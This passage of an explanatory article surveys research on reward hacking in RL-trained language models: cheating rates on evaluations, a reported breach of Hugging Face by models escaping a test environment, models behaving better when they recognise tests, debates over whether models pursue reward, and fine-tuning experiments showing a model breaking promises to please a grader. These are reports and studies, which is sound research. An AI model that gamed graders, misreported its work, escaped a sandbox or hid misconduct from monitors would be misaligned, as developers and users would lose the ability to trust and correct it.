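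These experiments show that RL against a flawed grader can produce exploits, whether the grader is a program or a judging model. It is still an inference that RLVR produces more of them than training on human preferences would have. If it does, part of the reason may be that developers can train for longer against an automatic check, which costs little to run and needs no human labels. In the OLMo models, the shortcuts appeared only after longer training. To compare the two kinds of reward directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one with a learned reward model and the other with an automatic check, and use a stricter grader to count the exploits in both.

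## How often do current models exploit the checks on them?

Several organisations now test released models for exploits, which they usually call cheating. Some count failed attempts as well as successful ones, so their figures can cover more than those from the training experiments, which count accepted exploits. On one set of tasks in late 2026, cheating rates for leading models ranged from under 1% to over 60%.

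### Scoring a model that cheats

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focused on OpenAI's o3, though METR had seen similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run. o3's exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another of METR's task sets. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. METR also suggested that the RE-Bench tasks might be harder, or that the software around the model might explain the difference.

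A year later, METR (2026) could not measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with any confidence because the model cheated. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

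| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating runs as failures underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes overrates one that could not. Excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but does not give the rate. In its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

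### Cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in five models for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models had to find a hidden string, called a flag, by hacking a simulated system, and nobody prompted them to cheat. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution and attacking a system other than the target.

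The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. With that many runs, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the larger one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

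AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. It concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out an effect of capability, and AISI did not vary the training.

These rates are lower bounds because AISI used a language model to search the record of each run for cheating, and it can miss cases. Asking the models was also unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its cases.

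In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Rogero suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs, and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the task without cheating in only 26.1%. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 37.1% of the passes and 15.4% of these runs, and either figure could reasonably be called the cheating rate. Two earlier audits had reported much lower figures, 0.3% of all logs in one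 and 3.4% of successful runs in the other.

Dreadnode also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prompt against cheating made four models cheat more often.

### Ordinary office and engineering work

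In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking in 20 models. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model.

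Gray Swan counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The table combines figures from Gray Swan's site with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

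| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models were given the same test, so differences in tasks or definitions cannot explain these gaps. Which company made the model does not explain them alone either, since Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

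The averages can hide large differences between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so Fable 5.2's 4.1% could reflect a slight tendency to cheat in many scenarios or a strong tendency in one. An employer who wanted agents for a task like that one would need to know which of the two was true.

### When a model recognises a test

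Low rates are reassuring only if models behave the same way outside the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment on this, using a single honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting exploit. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

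Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it thinks the work is real. If it recognised four out of five tests in a benchmark, its measured cheating rate would be 12.4%, well below the 34% rate in work it thought was real. If it became better at recognising tests, it would appear more honest on the benchmark even if it still cheated just as often in work it thought was real.

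This experiment is weak evidence that Fable 5.2's other low scores have this cause. It covered one environment and took a couple of days, and its author calls the findings very tentative. The added sentence might also have given the model a hint about what the user wanted. But the author also found that some runs that first looked like false alarms by the grader were real cheating, in which Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The author's impression was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at avoiding more recognisable exploits.

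In Anthropic's automated audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which might have become better, worse or just different.

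METR raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Gray Swan's results now show very little cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. This could be because the models are better trained or because they are better at recognising tests, and it is impossible to tell which from the rates alone.

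### The Hugging Face incident

A rate also doesn't measure how much harm a single exploit can do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left the test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were apparently looking for answers to the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

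OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report found that the agents had also accessed other companies' environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to the agents. The staff on call underestimated how serious the problem was and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

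RL may have contributed to the breach by making the models more persistent. An agent that keeps trying after a setback will complete more tasks, so RL that rewards completion can strengthen this habit. OpenAI's report describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. But the models could have learned about hacking from text, and the evaluation was a test of hacking. OpenAI's plans for improving alignment after the incident include both pretraining and RL, so they don't show how much either contributed.

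### Comparing the rates

The rankings change between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same score on Gray Swan's tracker, but on an unfinished benchmark by peralice's group, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with its agent software, but AISI measured a slightly lower rate for it than for GPT-5.4.

Reported rates differ partly because studies define cheating differently. Gray Swan counts deleting another team's file as cheating, although this need not involve attacking a grader. Thaman's benchmark counts skipping a verification step, which many people would call carelessness. AISI's rate includes attempts that gained the model nothing, whereas Dreadnode's 37.1% covers only runs that passed. Tasks also differ in how many exploits they offer, how hard the honest solution is and what the prompt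 forbids.

Estimates also disagree because studies detect exploits in different ways. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds exploits into programming tasks so that software can detect their use without human inspection or judging models. This should make the count more reliable for those exploits. The count would be less informative about a model that had learned to spot planted exploits but still used accidental ones, as Fable 5.2 may have done.

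Even a perfectly measured exploit rate would not show whether a model learned to cheat through imitation or RL, because developers use both to train leading models. Gemini 3.8 Flash might have learned its exploits during RL with weak graders, or RL might have made it better at using tricks it had already learned from text. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could be due to SFT on honest solutions, RL with stricter graders, or the model recognizing the test. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closer to isolating the effect of RL.

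## Is reward what a trained model is trying to get?

A model may write programs that store the answers to unit tests because RL reinforced such programs, or because it chooses whatever it expects the grader to accept. Both kinds of model could cheat equally often on the same tests, so exploit rates cannot distinguish them, but they could behave very differently once the tests change. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which description fits models trained by RL.

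### Three meanings of "optimization target"

Some of the disagreement is about what "optimization target" means. The phrase can mean the quantity that a training algorithm increases. For policy-gradient methods, nobody disputes that this is J(θ), the expected reward on answers drawn from the model. The phrase can also mean what the trained model pursues, which is the outcome that best predicts its choices when things that occurred together in training no longer do. Or it can mean what developers select for when they try several training recipes and keep one.

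Training can select a model for getting reward without making reward the model's goal. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, yet people use contraception. Similarly, training could raise a coding model's expected reward even if the model is trying to pass tests or finish the user's task, or has no particular goal. The developers might then keep the model because customers like it.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

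The best-known case against assuming that trained models pursue reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). It starts from the policy-gradient update, in which reward only scales the change to the weights. Nothing in that calculation makes reward itself a goal. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

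Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing trash, bins and arm movements, so the button strengthens its responses to those things. Later the robot learns what the button does. On Turner's account it still has no reason to press it, because it never made decisions for the sake of the button, so training never strengthened such decisions. The possibility that the robot was thinking about reward during training isn't enough to conclude that it will pursue reward. If the room was blue, it could equally have been thinking about blue walls, and nobody expects the training to make it pursue those.

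Turner argues that although RL selects models that get high reward, they need not pursue reward, because selecting for something does not in general produce agents that pursue it. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever coincides with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

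Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume very thorough exploration, and real agents do not try everything. Turner argues that, by the same logic, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force a person to travel there and take it. An agent that pursued clean rooms would even have a reason to avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would turn it into an agent that pressed buttons instead of picking up trash.

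Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner never claimed that RL could not produce such an agent. In the essay, Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake and expects capable agents to place some secondary value on it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy according to how its actions turned out and do not plan with a model of the environment. The essay also does not analyse the important case of RL that starts from a pretrained language model.

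That case weakens the comparison with the blue wall, because a grader, unlike a blue wall, is present in every task when a model is trained on mathematics, programming and customer service. Turner conceded that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-focused thinking across many tasks, but each task-specific skill only in its own setting. The reply was that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, so pursuing reward remains one of several possible results.

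Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of this but thought that few people had made the mistake Turner described. He thought that the essay's title blurs the distinction between the algorithm's target and the policy's, and that most RL researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each separately. Turner disagreed, and later described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, seemed to argue that RL trains reward maximisers by default.

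### Agents that plan

An agent that plans may pursue reward more directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, explores possible continuations and favours moves that lead to a high predicted result. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that such a system does optimise reward. Its neural network estimates how good a position is, but more searching corrects the network's errors, and with unlimited search the program would choose according to the game's actual reward. Go programs of this type are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin. When they are ahead, they give up territory to make victory safer, which a program with a mere habit of taking territory would not do.

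Turner replied that the search mostly relies on the network's learned estimates, so the whole system may pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning. This seems accurate for a program that searches briefly, but not for one that searches long enough to overrule the network. Whether a program pursues winning or reward hardly matters in chess and Go, where the two are the same event, but it would matter if the reward came from a grader with bugs.

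Branwen also pointed out that model-free training can produce a policy that behaves as though it plans. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the left one is better. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and if someone swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one until further training changes its weights. A network that receives its history of rewards as input and trains through many swaps learns to switch levers after a few failures, and it can then do this with its weights frozen.

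Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is four times as likely if a swap has occurred, so five failures in a row are 1,024 (4⁵) times as likely. If the chance of a swap beforehand was 1 in 500, a swap is now about twice as likely as no swap, and switching first becomes the better choice at the fifth failure. A network that switches at that point is tracking where reward comes from, even though it was trained with REINFORCE.

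This example shows that Turner's restriction to model-free methods does not determine what the trained policy will do. The example depends on the network seeing its rewards, and a language model usually does not see them while writing an answer. But a coding agent that runs tests and reads the results sees something very close to a reward, and can change its approach within a single attempt.

### A model that understands its training

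Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, argued more generally that if a model understands its situation well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, and that gradient descent should gradually favour whatever scores better. The two approaches score differently in ordinary training because graders are imperfect. If five of 100 coding problems have a wrong test, a model that always writes correct programs passes 95, while an equally skilled model that writes whatever the tests accept passes all 100. Training can therefore favour the second approach even if the model never stumbles on a hidden button.

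Turner objected that this explains why something ought to happen but not how. RL often fails to find the highest reward. If a game gave an enormous bonus for a sequence of 300 precise actions, an agent that never happened to perform the sequence would never learn it. Christiano had anticipated this sort of reply by asking how GPT-3, which began with random weights, came to process the meanings of words if gradient descent can only strengthen thoughts a network already has.

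Turner's objection is convincing for strategies that a model never samples. It is less convincing for reasoning about graders, which human text describes at length and reasoning models already write down. In the coding run by Beigi and colleagues, for example, the model wrote that a trick would pass the tests without solving the problem. Ngo argued that a sufficiently capable policy will know what reward is just from knowing about machine learning, and that if reward becomes useful to it as a means, it could plausibly come to value reward for its own sake too.

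### What training and developers select for

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts the rival views into one framework. It asks how far acting on a given motivation would cause training to keep that motivation. Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Three quite different systems could earn the maximum:

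- A reward-seeker does whatever it expects to score well.
- A schemer has some long-term goal, and scores well so that developers will deploy it and leave the goal intact.
- A "kludge" has a collection of narrower drives, perhaps one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, which together happen to produce the best-scoring answers.

Training rewards all three equally, so developers cannot tell from the reward record which one they have. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore weigh other considerations. A single general goal works in settings the model has never seen, and RL would strengthen it in every environment, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which favours kludges, and a few habits may be enough if developers use only a few types of grader. Current models also stay fairly close to what they learned in pretraining, and many probably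 finish RL without trying some of the exploits that would have been rewarded. A model that does what developers intended is at a disadvantage whenever the grader has bugs, although it may still emerge if training pressure is weak.

A 2023 post replying to Turner argued that reward is at least the target of the researchers who design RL algorithms, since they select methods that produce high-scoring policies. Its author guessed that Dreamer, an algorithm built to master many kinds of task, would produce policies closer to reward maximisers than algorithms whose designers cared less about performance. Turner doubted that this selection pressure was strong enough to make policies care about reward.

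The pressure may even work against reward-seeking, because developers test models before releasing them, and a model that openly pursued reward at users' expense would do badly. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that a strict reward-seeker is no longer the best-adapted system once developers inspect what they have trained. Inspection could favour models that do what developers intended, but it could also favour schemers capable of passing it.

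### Gaming a task and seizing the reward

By 2025 language models were exploiting graders so often that people asked Turner whether the 2022 essay had been wrong. Turner replied in a post published on December 19, 2025 that the essay was about reward optimisation, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. An influential 2016 definition of reward hacking had combined this with specification gaming, which covers exploits like the lookup table. Turner considers nearly everything observed so far to be specification gaming.

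The main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude by stages from milder exploits to altering its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about once in 4,100, even though the function was plainly broken. This is evidence against a strong general drive to tamper, but further training could still make tampering more common. An RL run with 256 answers per step would sample behaviour that rare about once every 16 steps, and if tampering actually raised the reward used in training, each case would make the next more likely.

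The trials also tested only tampering. A model could choose actions because they earn reward without tampering with the reward function. Turner acknowledges that nobody knew how to test for this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely, copying how AIs talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

The distinction is useful, but it fits the 2022 definition awkwardly. When a unit test is wrong, a model that reliably stores the expected answers is choosing to get the reward rather than complete the task, which sounds like a reward optimizer in the original sense. The 2025 essay excludes such a model by also requiring an attempt to influence the reward signal itself. That requirement is also hard to apply in some cases. One commenter mentioned a model that had to make a program run faster and instead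 altered the timer to report zero seconds. Another suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming.

Turner did withdraw one argument, which was that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in RL to become a system's main goal, when the system would not yet know what reward was. People, similarly, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already read about reward when RL begins, so RL could strengthen reward-focused thinking from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. The other two reasons are that models may imitate the stereotype of an AI that chases reward, and that deliberately making a language model prioritise reward would probably be easy, perhaps just by telling it to.

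Turner still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. A published result would refute this if it showed an RL-trained system that

- chooses a higher reward signal without task completion over task completion without it, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks;
- learned to do so through standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so; and
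- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Another prediction is about what causes the behaviour. The result would refute this prediction only if it also appeared in a model that had read nothing about AI, persisted after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs were removed, or came with a credible analysis tracing the behaviour to RL alone.

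The model in *Steering RL Training* would not be enough to refute either prediction. It arguably met the condition about influencing the signal when it replaced the function that ran its tests, but it did so through one loophole in one kind of task. Deceiving a grader also counts as influencing the signal, so a model that learned to mislead judges across many tasks might come closer to refuting the predictions than one that edited files. Researchers have also begun to measure reward-seeking in a looser sense, where a model does whatever it believes the grader rewards.

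### When the grader changes or disappears

Developers who only want to know whether a weak test suite will produce exploits can ignore most of this dispute, because the lookup table becomes more common under either view. However, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) warns against treating the behaviour and the motive as the same thing. On its account, a coherent drive for reward would be much more worrying than a set of coding habits, because a more capable model with the same drive could have reason to manipulate people or seize control.

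The Fibonacci task shows how the two could lead to different behavior. Suppose RL with three visible tests has produced two models that both store the expected outputs. One does this out of habit whenever it sees tests, and the other does whatever it expects to score well. Either could instead write a general program, which would be correct 90% of the time. The developers now truthfully tell both models that hidden tests will decide the reward in one run out of five, chosen at random.

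Stored answers always pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so they now earn an average reward of 0.8, against 0.9 for an honest attempt. If the reward-seeker believes the announcement, it will write honest programs in every run, without retraining. The model with the habit will keep storing answers until further training weakens the habit. If hidden tests applied to fewer than one run in ten, storing answers would still earn more than an honest attempt, and neither model would change.

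Random audits could restrain a reward-seeker with little effort because it adjusts its behavior to what it expects to be rewarded, but this flexibility also makes it dangerous when a new grader has a new flaw. If it can read the scoring script and sees that any program printing "PASS" gets full marks, it can exploit this immediately. A model that relies on habits from training would have no habit that fits. Mallen and Shlegeris raise the possibility that a model could store answers because training has taught it that developers want this. Convincing such a model otherwise could be enough to stop it, and its exploit would not come from any interest in the grader.

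| Situation | Habit of storing answers | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The visible tests used in training | Stores answers | Stores answers |
| Credible hidden tests in one run out of five | Stores answers until retrained | Writes a general program |
| A new grader with an obvious flaw | Probably misses the flaw | Exploits the flaw |
| A credible offer of control over its own reward | Probably carries on with the task | Sets the reward to the maximum |
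| A customer's project with no grader | Stores answers if the project resembles training | Depends on whether it acts as if graded |

The offer in the fourth row is part of a proposed experiment called an honest test. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), developers could honestly offer a model control of its weights and training inside an isolated container and see what it does. A model that cares only about its reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. But it would have to believe the developers, and it might suspect that they will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

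It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do when no reward is available. One commenter on Turner's later essay thought the question might hardly matter, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Another replied that future models may keep learning while in use. Redwood Research expects that even without such learning, a reward-seeker could well act as though it were in training, because it cannot rule that out. It might then behave well for customers as long as it thought someone might grade the work carefully, and cut corners where it expected only a superficial check.

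The motive also affects whether one copy of a model can monitor another. A schemer might not report its copy's misconduct if both share a long-term goal. A monitor that pursues only its own reward gains nothing from the copy's success, so it would probably report the misconduct. Redwood Research expects this to hold until the misconduct becomes too subtle for developers to recognise, when reporting it might no longer earn reward.

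Developers could try to train away reward-seeking after detecting it, but this could make it harder to detect. Training against tests that honestly offer a model reward may teach it not to believe the offer. This training could also favour a model that seeks continued influence over what the deployed system does and would turn down the reward in order to be deployed.

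## What do measurements of reward-seeking show?

When a grader rewards exactly what developers intended, a model that aims to do the task and a model that aims to get the grader's approval give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the model believes the grader rewards something other than what users or developers want.

The easiest way to test for reward-seeking is to write a prompt in which the user asks for one thing and a grader rewards another. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a snapshot from partway through training) for a random odd number, while metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present this as a hand-picked example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They argue that such prompts measure reward-seeking unreliably,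 because a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see. For instance, when GPT-5.5 was given a prompt saying that graders preferred single quotation marks, its reasoning included the thought that this might be a trap.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the models' beliefs through training instead. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model learns to predict invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. Documents that showed AI models following a preference could teach the model to imitate them, so the documents in the new study describe only what the grader and other authorities prefer, and never how a model responds. By contrast, in 2025 Anthropic had fine-tuned models on documents that described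 Claude as cheating often or never.

Most of these preferences concern Python style, such as whether to build a list with a one-line list comprehension or a longer for-loop. Both work, so a model that switches is probably doing so to satisfy someone's preference.

Teaching a model what one authority wants at a time didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want them too. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions might use them because it assumes that users like them.

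Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences. The rival was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that ought to matter little, EU law. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on about 9,200 documents each, swapping the preferences between copies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the grader gap as

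grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the rival prefers its opposite − rate of f when the grader prefers its opposite and the rival prefers f

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions. Suppose the first copy uses them in 70% of answers and the second in 40%. The gap is then +30 percentage points, in the grader's favour. If the rates were the other way round, the gap would be −30 and the model would be siding with the rival. A model that just likes list comprehensions might use them 90% of the time in both copies, which gives a gap of zero.

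Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, so many of the comparisons use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 40% to 70% is about 1.25 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% is about 2.4, even though it is only nine percentage points.

### The gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an RL run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap against each of the three rivals grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. If RL had made the model more responsive to any authority it had read about, those gaps should have grown too.

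The growth was clear on short Python exercises, but on a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, an agent needs an editing tool to finish a coding job but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

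| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke the promise. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

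RL seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought would score well. It did not simply make the model more willing to lie, because the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so most of the difference came from the documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty.

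### Checks on models with known training

Redwood Research supplied two models for an independent check. It had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 by RLVR on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the unit tests. On list comprehensions in short exercises, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. These results matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more explicitly.

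The documents never mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why the model also adopted the grader's Python preferences. Training on exploits appears to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something broader. The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is weaker, and its gaps on the broken-promise task were small or negative.

Højmark and colleagues also used SFT to make three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one that favoured the grader, one that favoured users and one that favoured OpenAI's leadership. On short exercises, the method identified the right authority every time. But on three other coding tests, it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the gaps did move towards users. That is plausible, but it means a single gap can point to the wrong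 authority. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to another are probably more reliable than its absolute size.

### Doubts about the method

The same researchers also measured the o3 checkpoints by stating the conflict in the prompt, and the result did not agree with the fine-tuning result. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow, and in several conditions it was larger at the early checkpoint. The researchers suggest that the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested, and note that it was worse at following instructions in general. They prefer the fine-tuning result partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase during RL, which is somewhat circular, since the measurement was supposed to find out whether it does. The Redwood models support the method better, because there was independent evidence that they had learned to cheat.

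Better recall of the documents is another possible explanation. On ten of the 14 tests, the researchers looked at the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning. The late checkpoint mentioned the preferences from the documents in about 11% of these answers, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers that recalled a preference correctly, but that filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten tests.

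On the four tests where the researchers counted mentions of each authority separately, nearly all the mentions were of the grader. A model that recalls the grader's preference but not the leadership's is not knowingly choosing between them. Some of the growth could therefore come from RL making models more likely to think of graders, rather than more willing to defy developers. The honesty transcript is better evidence of defiance, but it is one hand-picked example.

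Graders may also come to mind because they are more closely related to code than company executives are. The researchers suggest testing this by making Python's official style guide the rival authority, but they have not run that test.

Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and the evidence of growth comes from a single RL run. Repeating one setup five times on a smaller model gave rates between 82% and 88%, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the fine-tuning had not worked.

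More capable models may learn to recognise implanted beliefs. A search of about 80,000 answers found only one in which a model suspected that the information was false, but the search would have missed any doubts that a model didn't write down.

The o3 results are weak evidence about the released version of o3, which did have safety training. But safety training does not necessarily remove the tendency, since the released gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points.

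### Reasoning about graders during training

Anthropic has found related evidence by looking inside its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, though most of the changes were in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

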